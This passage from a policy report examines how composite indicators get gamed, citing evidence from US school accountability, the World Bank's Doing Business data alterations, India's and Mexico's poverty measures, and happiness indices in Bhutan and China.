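| 2015–17 | Waivers, then the move to ESSA | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.040 |
| 2017–19 | ESSA | 0.038 | −0.018 | 0.055 |
| 2022–24 | ESSA | 0.050 | −0.002 | 0.052 |

The gap between gains on state tests and gains on NAEP was about the same size under ESSA as in 2009–11. In 2009–11, the gain on NAEP was 40% as large as the gain on state tests. In both ESSA periods, state test results improved while NAEP results declined slightly. The table omits 2013–15, when most states were changing their tests, and 2019–22, which includes the pandemic.

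The average gap since 2009 is 0.045, about half of what studies of the 1990s and 2000s found. Most of that drop came before ESSA, so the law's extra indicators can't have caused it. Because the two tests may measure somewhat different skills, reardon and colleagues describe the gap without attributing it to gaming. Many states had also introduced new tests around 2015, and inflation tends to be fastest while teachers are still learning what a test contains. This could have hidden some benefit from the broader formulas.

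A simpler explanation is that the formulas did not broaden as much as the list of indicators suggests. Ho and Polikoff note that proficiency in reading and mathematics still plays a major role in state ratings and may drive what educators do. As in the Soviet reforms, an indicator can be on the official list but have little effective weight.

### Graduation and absence

Graduation rates rose sharply in the NCLB years, and they looked easy to game because schools award the credits and control the records. *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether accountability caused the rise and how much of it was gaming. Rates rose more in states where more districts had started below the required level, which suggests that accountability caused much of the rise.

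Credit recovery, in which pupils who have failed a course take a shorter version, often online, to earn the credit, may have inflated graduation rates. Harris and colleagues found that it had increased in Louisiana, consistent with some lowering of standards, but not by nearly enough to explain the rise in graduation. Other tactics can raise one school's rate without affecting the national rate. For example, if a school moves a likely dropout to another school's rolls, the pupil still counts nationally. Harris and colleagues concluded that some of the rise was strategic but that a substantial part reflected real gains in education.

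This is encouraging evidence for adding graduation to the formula, but it is weaker than a NAEP comparison because a diploma does not measure how much its holder knows. External checks on diplomas have also become rarer. Most states required pupils to pass an exit exam around 2010, but only 13 still had a traditional one by 2018–19. Dropping the exams probably explains little of the rise in graduation rates, since research had found that the exams reduced graduation only modestly.

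According to Giving Compass, an audit released in 2018 found that educators in Washington, DC, had manipulated attendance records for pupils who graduated in 2017, with the worst abuses at Dunbar High School. Pupils who missed too many classes were supposed to fail, so marking them present helped them graduate. Now that the district's formula also includes chronic absence, the same false entry would improve both the graduation rate and the chronic absence rate.

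States usually count pupils as chronically absent if they miss at least 10% of school days for any reason, or 18 days in a 180-day year. By 2025, 37 states and Washington, DC, used this measure to judge schools, according to Attendance Works (2025), a group that campaigns to reduce absence. States still disagree about what counts as a day of attendance. If a district counts a pupil who turns up for one lesson as present all day, its schools can cut their absence rate without any more teaching. A school that quickly drops missing pupils from its roll also has fewer absences to report. Attendance Works found that enrolment rules probably affect the figures, and that only a few states require extensive efforts to reach missing pupils before a school drops them.

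There is less evidence of how often schools take these opportunities for gaming. K-12 Dive reported that some schools claimed to have no chronically absent pupils, which could be dishonesty or poor record-keeping. If recorded absence falls after a state adds the indicator, the records alone are not enough to tell whether attendance improved or schools marked it more generously. NAEP could provide a rough check, since pupils who take it are asked how many days of school they missed in the previous month.

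Illinois has decided to remove attendance from its school ratings, according to *Illinois to eliminate poor attendance from school ratings*, an article by Illinois Policy, an advocacy group that opposes the change. If the theory is right, schools there will put less effort into attendance and have less reason to falsify attendance records.

### How much of the learning was real?

Inflated scores can hide real improvement, and NAEP results show some in mathematics. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, compared states that had school accountability before NCLB with states that did not, for which the law was a bigger change. If the law improved learning, NAEP scores should have risen further above their earlier trend in the states without prior accountability. Fourth-grade mathematics scores did, by about 0.23 standard deviations by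 2007, and disadvantaged pupils gained most. The study found no improvement in reading.

These gains are on NAEP, so drilling for a state's own test cannot explain most of them. The comparison assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have continued on their earlier trends, and it covers only the subjects that schools had most reason to teach. Ho and Polikoff cite evidence that schools took time from subjects the law did not count. Still, accountability produced a sizeable real gain despite a narrow formula.

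High stakes may have been necessary to motivate real effort. Early research found that states that attached consequences to school results saw greater benefits than states that only published report cards. The English and Welsh health services showed a similar pattern. By lowering the stakes, the Every Student Succeeds Act may therefore have reduced some real effort along with some gaming.

Texas, whose system inspired NCLB, had a similar mixture of real and inflated gains in the 1990s. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, by Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, found that the state's fourth-graders improved significantly more than the national average on NAEP's mathematics test, but less than on the state's own test.

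A 2016 study of Texas high schools by David Deming and colleagues, described by Ho and Polikoff, tracked what pupils went on to earn, which schools could not drill for. Schools at risk of a "low performing" label raised their pupils' test scores, and those pupils were later more likely to finish college and had higher salaries at age 25. In higher-performing schools, accountability had a negative effect, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test, such as special education.

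## What happened when governments chased a composite country ranking?

The World Bank's Doing Business index measured business regulation, not wellbeing, but it is the best-documented case of a composite under pressure. The countries it ranked were also the Bank's owners and borrowers. The Bank published the index every year from 2003 to 2019, and abandoned it in 2021 after investigators described how Bank staff had altered the data for four countries. In Soviet factories, English hospitals and American schools, by contrast, the false figures mostly came from the people being judged.

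### How the index worked

The last edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies. According to the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), each ranking used 41 indicators on ten topics, from starting a business to resolving insolvency. About 490,000 data points went into the indicators every year, or roughly 2,600 per economy.

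The World Bank's *Common misconceptions about Doing Business* divides the indicators into two types. Legal indicators scored what the law said, for example about lenders' rights. "Time and motion" indicators measured what it took to complete a task such as registering a company. *Ease of Doing Business in China*, from the 2020 edition, reports that starting a business there took four procedures and nine days, which helped China score 94.1 out of 100 on that topic. The simple average of China's ten topic scores was 77.9, which ranked it 31st.

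To make countries comparable, the questions concerned a standard small or medium-sized company in each country's largest business city. For the most populous countries, the Bank added the second-largest business city, so China's figures came from Shanghai and Beijing. A reform that helped only such companies in those two cities could raise the score of a country of 1.4 billion people. The World Bank's *About Doing Business* lists its sources as laws and regulations, local professionals, the governments of the countries covered and the Bank's regional staff. Both the governments and the regional staff had an interest in the result.

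Some governments made the rank an official goal. In May 2012, Vladimir Putin signed a decree ordering the Russian government to raise the country from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. In the Philippines, the National Competitiveness Council began monitoring the indicators in 2011, when the country ranked 148th of 183, according to a column in the Inquirer. Ministers hoped a better rank would attract foreign investors, and some World Bank loans required the kinds of reforms the index rewarded. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, used the figures on starting a business to help decide which countries could receive its grants.

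A government could raise its ranking by regulating businesses better, by changing only what the index measured, or by pressuring the people who compiled it.

### Real reforms and reforms on paper

Many of the reforms behind rising scores did take place. In 2019 a director at the Bank doubted that Jordan deserved to top the list of most improved countries and sent an employee there to check. The employee reported that the data were correct. The director also suspected Azerbaijan's results, but an internal check confirmed the large majority of its reforms. These findings are fairly credible because the staff reached them even though their boss hoped for the opposite. But they don't show that the reforms left businesses better off.

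China's rise to 31st, from 85th on the corrected figures two editions earlier, is harder to classify. After the earlier poor result, the Bank's leaders and Chinese officials set up advisory projects aimed specifically at improving the country's Doing Business results. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the score would not show whether it reached firms outside Shanghai and Beijing.

The best independent check comes from the Bank's own Enterprise Surveys, which ask firms what happened to them. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) used African data and found that measures of the law, such as the Doing Business indicators, were "virtually uncorrelated" with firms' answers. The gap between law and practice was also wider where the formal rules were more burdensome. Firms there often avoided the official procedure by making a deal with officials,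 which had its own drawbacks.

Kar, Pritchett and colleagues explain in *Doing business in a deals world* that this undermines the index because its compilers assumed that firms got their permits according to the rules and that officials made the required checks before granting them. Where neither is true, a government that repeals a rule improves its score and may change little else. Critics had warned for years that countries were adopting symbolic legal reforms to improve their rank, according to Asia Times.

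The Bank replied that the time-and-motion indicators did take account of practice. This is a fair point about the design, but it does not explain the missing correlation.

These survey results don't prove gaming, because law and practice would differ in many African countries even without the index. To show score inflation, researchers would need survey answers from before and after a government began chasing its rank. The surveys do show that a government could gain points without firms noticing, which made changing the law an attractive way to climb.

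The Philippines may be an example. It had climbed to 95th of 190 countries by the ranking's last edition. The Bank's newer index scores law and practice separately. On that index, the Philippines is in the top quarter for its rules, around the middle for public services and in the bottom fifth for efficiency, according to Liveable Cities (2026). These scores are consistent with reform mainly on paper, but also with a civil service that could not keep up with well-meant laws.

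### Seven places for China

The account of what happened inside the Bank comes mostly from Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, and they reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital and needed China's support. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that their country's rank, 78th, did not reflect its reforms. The investigators did not accuse them of acting improperly. In October 2017, the final draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. Its score had risen, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

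Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, discussed with the index's managers how to improve China's result. They first considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the issue on 18 October and ruled this out for political reasons. A manager then suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average of the two. This would not have worked either, because it would also have helped other countries with two measured cities.

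Finally, a small group of managers looked for individual data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" elsewhere in the report. A Chinese law on secured loans met both conditions. Experts disagreed about its effect, and because the law was unique to China, giving it more credit would not change any other country's score. The team had originally refused to give the law full credit but now raised its score. Together with changes to the figures for starting a business and paying taxes, this returned China to 78th, its rank the year before.

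When the Bank corrected the data in December 2020, China's score fell from 65.3 to 64.6, according to Swarajya's *World Bank Revises Down China's Ease of Doing Business 2018 Ranking*. The alterations had therefore added 0.7 points, or a tenth of a point for each place gained.

Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva had played a key part. Managers told them that she had asked Simeon Djankov, an adviser and co-founder of the index, to see the report through to publication. A senior director recalled that she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". Djankov said he had no role in revising the report, and Georgieva denied asking him to get involved. The investigators believed the managers, whose account matched emails and building entry records. They found no proof that Kim had ordered anyone to change data. Kim said that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be kept informed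 for an instruction.

Georgieva was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the findings came out. In an IMF statement (IMF, 2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" as they related to her role. *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021) reports that the IMF's board said its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly, and declared its full confidence in her. The dispute is about who was responsible, since the Bank had already accepted that the data were wrong.

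### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Azerbaijan

The changes to the 2020 edition involved less money for the Bank and a much less senior official. Djankov, by now a director, had doubted that Jordan belonged at the top of the most-improved list. When Jordan's data held up, he had the team look for ways to lift Saudi Arabia above it. Staff gave Saudi Arabia one more point for legal rights and reduced the estimated time its firms spent complying with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so staff adjusted its figure too, though this did not affect its rank.

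The extra legal-rights point added 5 to the score for getting credit, a topic with 20 points in total, 12 for legal rights and eight for credit information. This raised the overall score by 0.5, when a change of 0.7 had been enough to move China seven places.

Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for a large programme of advice, some of it on matters the index measured. In January 2019 Djankov had said in a speech there that this advice would bring significant gains in the country's Doing Business results. The Bank was in effect being paid to help a country improve its results in an index the Bank itself produced. Most of the employees the investigators interviewed raised this conflict of interest.

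Djankov believed that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the local professionals who answered the questionnaires, which would itself have been gaming. Staff had confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he ordered them to leave out three. He also brought forward a change in how the index scored the protection of minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The omissions alone lowered the country's score by nearly two points and removed it from the most improved countries. Djankov maintained that both decisions made the report more accurate. The Bank's managers later described the scoring change as technically sound, but made too late in the process.

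Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that, on the corrected figures, Saudi Arabia was no longer the most improved country and Azerbaijan was back in the top ten.

### Many small judgements, all bent the same way

Suppose an index averages 40 indicators, and ten of them each depend on a judgement that could reasonably go either way and is worth 10 points on that indicator. Changing one of these judgements in a country's favour raises its overall score by 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25 points. Changing three raises it by 0.75 points, about what China needed.

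An honest compiler will settle some of the ten generously and others strictly, so the errors tend to cancel out, which is a good reason to average many indicators. But a compiler under pressure settles all ten the same way, and the errors add up. If honest compilers would have settled half of them generously and half strictly, the country's score ends up 1.25 points too high. That would have been worth about a dozen places if the whole ranking were as crowded as it was around China.

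With a broad index, compilers can nearly always find something small and defensible to change. A single indicator would have given them at most one judgement to manipulate, and doing so would have moved the score by the full 10 points, which is hard to justify. Publishing ranks makes the problem with broad indexes worse, because countries in the middle have almost identical scores and a small change can alter their rank.

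This kind of gaming resembles changing the measure itself, except that the compilers changed the inputs and left the formula alone. It also fits the prediction that using many indicators doesn't prevent gaming when they share a weakness. One team compiled all 41 indicators, so anyone who could pressure that team could influence any of them.

The team's internal controls required three people to review every figure, but five of the nine irregular changes that staff later reported had passed all three reviews. Of the 15 team members whom the World Bank's auditors interviewed, nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it. Many feared for their jobs, and for some on short-term contracts, losing the job could have meant leaving the United States.

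The auditors also examined all 112 changes the team had made late in the production of three editions. Nine lacked a properly documented reason, the same nine that staff had already reported. The other 103 may all have been legitimate, but a biased judgement with a plausible written reason would have looked the same.

The Bank had already ordered an external audit of Chile's ranking in 2018, after a separate controversy. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had justified his concern that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

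### The replacement

The World Bank (2021) announced on 16 September 2021 that it was ending Doing Business. Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), covered 50 economies in 2024 and 101 in 2025. In *Business Ready 2025* (2025), the World Bank promised an edition covering 164 economies by the end of 2026, but it had not published this edition as of early December.

B-READY also has ten topics, but it gives each economy a score on every topic and on three "pillars" instead of one overall rank. The pillars are the rules, the public services that support them, and how easily firms can operate in practice. Their average scores in 2025 were 66, 54 and 60, respectively. Scores for rules varied much less between countries than scores for services, which the Bank attributes partly to laws being easier to update. If so, the rules are still the easiest part of the index to improve, but readers can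 now see from the separate pillar scores when a government has improved nothing else.

For most topics, the practical scores now come from the Enterprise Surveys, which used to be an outside check on the index. The 2025 edition used answers from 58,000 firms. A government would find it much harder to influence a random sample of that size than the three to five experts who fill in each questionnaire. The survey data can be out of date, however, because the Bank repeats the surveys in each country only every three years. Two topics still depend entirely on experts: insolvency and starting a business, which was one of the topics on which staff had altered China's data. Few firms have recent experience of either.

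Other safeguards protect the compilers. Governments have to use set channels, and the World Bank says its staff do not modify data at meetings about particular topics. It also shares the meeting schedule. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), which covers the version of the index that compares places within a country, has a section on dealing with undue pressure.

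The Bank also publishes detailed data and the means to reproduce its calculations. Outsiders could use these to find a wrong formula, but probably not to detect a repeat of what happened with China, where the arithmetic was correct but used incorrect inputs. To detect that, they would need to see the experts' original answers and the reasons for each judgement.

Dropping the overall rank lowers the stakes only somewhat. *Business Ready 2025* plots countries by the average of their three pillar scores, so anyone can rank countries by that average. The complaint in the Philippine column was that the country's scores had improved while its relative standing had not. The Bank also still intends the results to support its advisory work.

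Two editions are too few to judge whether the safeguards work. The number of countries doubled from the first to the second and the method changed slightly, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a country made a reform. A lack of scandals would not show that the safeguards work either, because the false figures for China appeared in October 2017 and the staff who knew about them did not report them until June 2020.

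## Have national poverty and happiness indices been gamed?

Doing Business was an outside body's rating of governments. With national poverty and happiness indices, the government that takes credit for a good result often also chooses the indicators and collects the data. This creates many opportunities for gaming, but there is much less evidence of it than for hospitals or schools. Most of that evidence concerns how governments design and present the figures, and only a little concerns false answers.

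### How the Alkire–Foster method counts the poor

Multidimensional poverty indices have had the most political influence. Many use a method with two cutoffs, which Alkire and Foster (2008) set out in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*. The first cutoff is the level below which a person counts as deprived in a given indicator, such as six years of schooling. Each person's score is the weighted sum of their deprivations, from 0 to 1. Anyone whose score reaches the second cutoff, usually 1/3, counts as poor.

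The index is the share of people who are poor (the headcount ratio, H) multiplied by the average score among the poor (the intensity of poverty, A). If 20 people in a village of 100 are poor and their average score is 0.4, the index is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08.

India's version has 12 indicators. NITI Aayog's *National Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2023), a report by the government's own think tank, gives the weights:

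| Dimension | Indicators and weights |
| --- | --- |
| Health (1/3) | Nutrition 1/6; child and adolescent mortality 1/12; maternal health 1/12 |
| Education (1/3) | Years of schooling 1/6; school attendance 1/6 |
| Standard of living (1/3) | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, housing, electricity, assets and bank account, 1/21 each |

A household with an undernourished member, a smoky stove, no proper toilet, a poorly built house and no bank account scores 1/6 + 4/21, or 0.357, so everyone in it counts as poor. If one member opens a bank account, the score falls to 0.310 and the household no longer counts as poor, even though the undernourished member is eating no better.

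The account also lowers the index by much more than its weight, because the index leaves out the deprivations of people below the cutoff. Each member of this household used to add 0.357 to the total and now adds nothing, a drop of seven and a half times the weight of a bank account. In a household with a score of 0.6, the same account would take only 0.048 per person off the total and would not change the headcount. An official who wanted quick results would therefore look for households just above the cutoff, much as teachers in Chicago concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. Multiplying by intensity does give the official some reason to help the very poorest, which a headcount alone would not.

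### India's official fall in poverty

According to the National Family Health Survey, the share of Indians in multidimensional poverty fell from 55.34% in 2005–06 to 24.85% in 2015–16 and 14.96% in 2019–21. The intensity of poverty, which is the average share of weighted deprivations that poor people experience, fell more slowly, from 54.96% to 44.39% over the whole period.

The figures soon became political. According to Mehrotra, an economist critical of the government's account, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Parliament during a no-confidence debate that 135 million people had left poverty in five years, and repeated the number in his Independence Day speech.

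An even larger number followed in January 2024. NITI Aayog's *Multidimensional Poverty in India Since 2005-06* (2024) put poverty at 29.17% in 2013–14, just before Modi took office, and 11.28% in 2022–23, which meant that 248 million people had escaped it. No survey took place in either year. The paper got the first figure by assuming that poverty fell by a constant 7.69% a year between the first two surveys. For the second, it assumed that the 10.66% annual fall between the last two surveys simply continued:

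14.96 × (1 − 0.1066)^2.5 ≈ 11.28.

Only 9.89 points of the 17.89-percentage-point fall were measured between two surveys. Another 4.32 points come from an estimate of poverty two years before the 2015–16 survey, which is fairly safe because there are surveys on either side of that date. The last 3.68 points are a forecast for 2022–23. An article in The Wire, an Indian news site, objected that the projections had no basis, given the shock of the pandemic. This is a strong objection to the 2022–23 figure, since more than 70% of the data in the latest survey predate the pandemic. NITI Aayog conceded that its estimates might not fully reflect Covid.

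The paper also reported that poverty had fallen faster since 2015–16 than in the decade before. This is true of the proportional rate of decline, which rose from 7.69% to 10.66% a year, but the decline in percentage points slowed from about 3.0 a year to 2.2. Proportional rates are a reasonable choice, because a country with little poverty left has fewer points to lose, but a government that preferred percentage points could have reported a slowdown from the same surveys.

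Another article in The Wire called the figure of 135 million a "sleight of hand". NITI Aayog multiplied the fall in the poverty rate by the population projected for 2021, about 1.37 billion. This gives how many more people would have been poor if the rate had not changed. The number of poor people fell by less because the population grew. If India had 1.30 billion people in 2015–16, the number fell by 118 million, from 323 million to 205 million.

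The government has a good case that much of the improvement was real. All 12 indicators improved between the last two surveys, and NITI Aayog links them to large programmes for toilets, cooking gas, electricity and food. Its press release, quoted by Mohanty (2024), defended the index as a globally recognised measure that captures more than money. NITI Aayog also cites World Bank estimates that the share of Indians living on less than $2.15 a day fell from 18.73% in 2015 to 11.9% in 2021. That 36% drop is close to the 40% drop in multidimensional poverty between the last two surveys.

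The World Bank series is a weaker independent check than it looks. India published no household consumption survey between those for 2011–12 and 2022–23, so the Bank had to rely on other sources for its estimates for the years in between. The government did conduct a survey for 2017–18, but withheld the results in 2019, citing problems with the data. The 2022–23 survey also pointed to a large fall in poverty since 2011–12, though its questionnaire had changed.

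Some critics also distrust the health survey. One economist told DW, for its article *India's poverty debate*, that data from the 2019–21 round must have caused substantial errors in the index. If so, the index could either overstate or understate poverty.

### The bank account indicator

India's index keeps the ten indicators of the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP publishes with researchers at Oxford, and adds maternal health and bank accounts. NITI Aayog says it added these because they are national priorities. But the 2015–16 survey had already found, as The Wire pointed out, that 90.3% of people had a bank or post office account. The committee that designed the index therefore added a test that nearly everybody passed. Its members came from 12 ministries and departments, including those responsible for banking, cooking gas and electricity, so officials helped choose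 the indicators for their own programmes.

Adding an easy test lowers the weight of the others. The standard of living accounts for a third of both indices. The global index splits that third equally among six indicators, so each has a weight of 1/18, while India's splits it among seven, so each has a weight of 1/21. Once the household in the example opens its account, it scores 1/6 + 3/21, or 0.310, in India's index. In the global index it scores 1/6 + 3/18, exactly a third, and still counts as poor.

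Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assumptions Matter* that even small changes like these affect poverty estimates, and that governments should not choose a method because it shows a decline. The global index put poverty in India at 16.4% in 2019–21, against 14.96% in the national one. The global index had also fallen by about 41% since 2015–16, when it was 27.7%. India's additions made poverty look slightly lower in both years but had almost no effect on how fast it fell.

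The separate indicators confirm that bank accounts explain little of the recent fall. The last column below gives each indicator's share of the total improvement between the last two surveys, with each fall in deprivation multiplied by the indicator's weight. These shares are only a rough guide to the index, because the index leaves out the deprivations of people who are not poor.

| Indicator | Deprived, 2005–06 | Deprived, 2015–16 | Deprived, 2019–21 | Share of recent improvement |
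| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank account | 58.1% | 9.7% | 3.7% | 6% |
| Electricity | 33.0% | 12.2% | 3.3% | 9% |
| Cooking fuel | 74.4% | 58.5% | 43.9% | 14% |
| Sanitation | 70.9% | 51.9% | 30.1% | 21% |
| Nutrition | 57.5% | 37.6% | 31.5% | 21% |

The indicators for bank accounts and electricity improved fastest in proportional terms, while nutrition improved much more slowly. In theory, gaming the indicators that are easiest to improve would produce this pattern, but so would an honest campaign, because opening an account is easier than feeding a child well for years.

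Timing is the best argument against gaming. The cabinet secretariat made the global index a target only in February 2020, when it listed 29 global indices in which it wanted India's position to improve. NITI Aayog published the first edition of the national index in November 2021, after the fieldwork for the latest survey had ended. Hardly anyone could therefore have opened a bank account, or helped someone else open one, to improve these results. State and district officials have since had the weights, the cutoff and district figures, so later surveys are the first real test of whether the index is being gamed.

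The drive to open accounts did have its own targets, and there is evidence that bank staff gamed one of them. Critics complained that many of the new accounts were empty, and in 2016 the *Indian Express* reported that bank staff were depositing one rupee in such accounts to reduce the number with a zero balance. The poverty index is open to a similar problem because it measures only whether somebody in the household has an account. In the World Bank's 2021 survey, about a third of account holders in India had not used their account in the past year.

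The cooking fuel indicator is harder to game. NITI Aayog reports that a government scheme has provided 100 million gas connections, but the health survey records what households say they mainly cook with. A family that receives a cylinder but goes back to firewood because it cannot afford the refill therefore still counts as deprived.

### Mexico's vanishing health coverage

Mexico's poverty measure shows what can happen when an indicator records enrolment in a service instead of the service people receive. People count as poor if their income is below a set line and they have at least one of six social deprivations, such as inadequate housing or no access to health services. CONEVAL, the public agency that evaluated social policy, introduced the measure in 2009. While CONEVAL was choosing a method, Alkire and Foster (2009) sent it a memo recommending the share of people who are poor multiplied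 by the average share of deprivations they face, partly because that figure falls whenever a poor person overcomes a deprivation, even if the person stays poor.

For the health indicator, access meant being enrolled in an insurance scheme or otherwise entitled to care. From 2004 a public scheme called Seguro Popular signed up tens of millions of people who had no insurance through a job. The government abolished it at the start of 2020. Official figures for the share of Mexicans without access to health services followed the scheme down and then up:

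| Year | Without access | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 38.4% | Seguro Popular expanding |
| 2012 | 21.5% | More than 50 million people enrolled |
| 2018 | 16.2% | Last survey before abolition |
| 2020 | 28.2% | Scheme abolished in January |
| 2022 | 39.1% | Replacement scheme in place |
| 2024 | 34.2% | Replacement reorganised |

Enrolment did bring some benefit. Gary King and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the scheme in *Public policy for the poor?* (2009). After ten months, fewer families in the areas where it was promoted faced ruinous medical bills, but people did not use health services more and their health was no better. Ten months may have been too short for slower gains to appear. Still, these results suggest that the early fall in the indicator reflected better financial protection more than better access to a doctor.

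The rise after 2018 may also overstate how many people lost cover. The new scheme was meant to cover everyone without other insurance and did not require them to enrol, so many people may not have known they were covered when surveyors asked. Clinics did not close on a scale that would match the figures. However, household spending on health rose by about 40% between 2018 and 2020, which suggests that some people did lose cover, although this is difficult to separate from the effects of the pandemic.

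This was probably not gaming. Seguro Popular began five years before the poverty measure, and the government that abolished it made its own figures much worse. But the case shows that paperwork can change the indicator substantially, so a government could improve it quickly by sending everybody a membership card.

CONEVAL's most useful intervention came in July 2016, when it publicly objected that INEGI, the national statistics institute, had changed how its interviewers collected income data without properly explaining the changes. In the new data, the incomes of the poorest tenth of households appeared to have risen by about a third in a year. INEGI had a plausible reason for the changes, since poor households often understate their incomes, and nobody showed that it had acted for political ends. But the new figures were not comparable with the old ones, and without CONEVAL's objection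 the official poverty rate might have dropped sharply because of a change in interviewing.

That separation between the two bodies has ended. In 2019 the government replaced CONEVAL's long-serving director days after he had criticised budget cuts. A constitutional reform in December 2024 abolished the agency, and INEGI took over its work in July 2025. A month later INEGI announced that poverty had fallen from 36.3% in 2022 to 29.6% in 2024. There is no sign that INEGI has gamed the measure: it has legal autonomy, kept CONEVAL's method and published the unfavourable health figure alongside the fall in poverty. But INEGI now both collects the income data and calculates the poverty rate, so if it changes its interviewing again, no other official agency is responsible for challenging the change.

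### Would making happiness a goal corrupt it?

Some researchers would replace the long list of indicators with one question about how satisfied people are with their lives. In *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) argue that the answers capture the net effect of everything that matters to a person. They also point out that dashboards let users pick whichever figures suit their agenda.

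A life-satisfaction score helps guard against effort diversion, because a government that neglects mental health to build roads should see the neglect in the answers. But the score depends entirely on what people tell an interviewer, so anyone who can influence the answers or the choice of respondents can raise it without improving any part of life.

In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer supported happiness research but argued that governments should not try to maximise a national happiness score. They reasoned that once the score matters politically, governments will try to manipulate it, as some had lowered unemployment figures by redefining who counted as unemployed. A government could, for example, leave prisons and care homes out of the survey. Citizens might also claim to be miserable to get more public money or to punish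 a party they dislike. Frey and Stutzer also objected on democratic grounds that maximising a score reduces people to "metric stations" when they should be taking part in decisions.

Their warning about governments is more convincing than the one about citizens. One answer among 10,000 barely changes an average, so an individual has little reason to lie unless somebody organises a campaign. A statistics office, however, can alter the sample or the wording of a question on its own. But the argument rests on analogies with other official statistics, because in 2007 hardly any government had attached consequences to a happiness score.

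### Bhutan and its policy screening

Bhutan is the obvious place to look for evidence, because it has made Gross National Happiness (GNH) an official goal. Despite its name, the GNH index mostly measures living conditions. It has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains, including health, education, time use, culture and psychological wellbeing. Under a version of the Alkire–Foster method, people count as happy if they have enough in at least 66% of the weighted indicators.

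In 2010, 59.1% of people fell short of that standard, and these people lacked enough in an average of 43.4% of the weighted indicators. The index was therefore 1 − (0.591 × 0.434), or 0.743. It rose to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022.

There is no good evidence that anyone gamed these results, but this is only mildly reassuring because little seems to depend on them. The increases are small, the surveys are years apart, and no district official faces anything like the pressure on the manager of an English hospital rated zero stars. Britain has also asked people about their life satisfaction since 2011 without any notable scandal, but there are few consequences for anybody if the answers get worse. Neither country has tested what happens to such a measure when the stakes are high.

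More depends on the score in Bhutan's policy screening. Officials rate a proposed policy on about two dozen criteria, including its likely effects on stress, equity and pollution, from 1 (negative) to 4 (positive), with 3 as neutral. A policy that averages less than 3 should go back for revision. In a widely repeated account, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining the World Trade Organization before screening the proposal, and 19 opposed it afterwards.

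If the account is accurate, the screening changed people's minds, which would be unusual for a checklist. But the scores are officials' forecasts, not measurements. With 24 criteria, changing six ratings from 2 to 3 raises the average by 0.25, and each change would be easy to defend. World Bank staff exploited similarly small judgements when they looked for ways to raise China's score. There is no evidence that Bhutanese officials did this, but it would be hard to detect.

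### Coached residents in China

Chinese cities have had more to gain from being rated as happy. Since 2007 a magazine belonging to Xinhua, the state news agency, has run an annual contest for the country's happiest city, and winners use the title to promote themselves. In 2011 Guangdong province, whose leaders had promised a "happy Guangdong", introduced an index that combined official statistics with a survey of residents. Local officials' careers depend on their superiors' assessments, so a public score could matter to them even if no formal bonus was tied to it.

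The best-known report of coaching comes from a related kind of survey, on prosperity. Around 2009, Chinese newspapers reported that officials in Nantong, a city in Jiangsu province, had given residents model answers, including what income to report, for a telephone survey on whether the area had become "moderately prosperous". The story was so well known that people online began using "being made prosperous" sarcastically. Later press reports describe local governments asking residents to answer "satisfied" if a surveyor called about public safety or services.

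These reports are credible evidence that some officials coached residents, partly because China's own media published them. They are weak evidence about happiness indices in particular, and they don't show how common coaching was or how much it raised any score. Measuring that would require someone independent of the local government to survey the same residents. The reports also show that Frey and Stutzer's list of dangers was incomplete. Frey and Stutzer expected governments to manipulate statistics and citizens to answer strategically, but in Nantong officials reportedly organised the citizens' answers.

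### The United Nations looks beyond GDP

In May 2026 a group of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general proposed a dashboard of 31 wellbeing indicators for every country. The indicators in *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026) range from life expectancy and homicide to loneliness and trust. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015. One of the 31 is a multidimensional poverty index, which is itself a composite.

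The experts also wanted a few headline figures, because a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator rises and another falls. They did not agree on which figures to use. One option they considered was household income adjusted for inequality. The other was the same figure, reduced further wherever a country fell short of a benchmark, such as the world median, in health or the environment.

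Much of the disagreement concerns how to weight the indicators, which is a separate choice from how to combine them, for example by averaging or multiplying. The group describes the equal weights of indices like the HDI as easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". Weights chosen by experts or public consultation depend on who is consulted, and weights derived from statistical patterns in the data hide value judgements. The second option would use people's own preferences, which are hard to measure. These arguments are about clarity and fairness, and the group does not ask which weights would be hardest to game.

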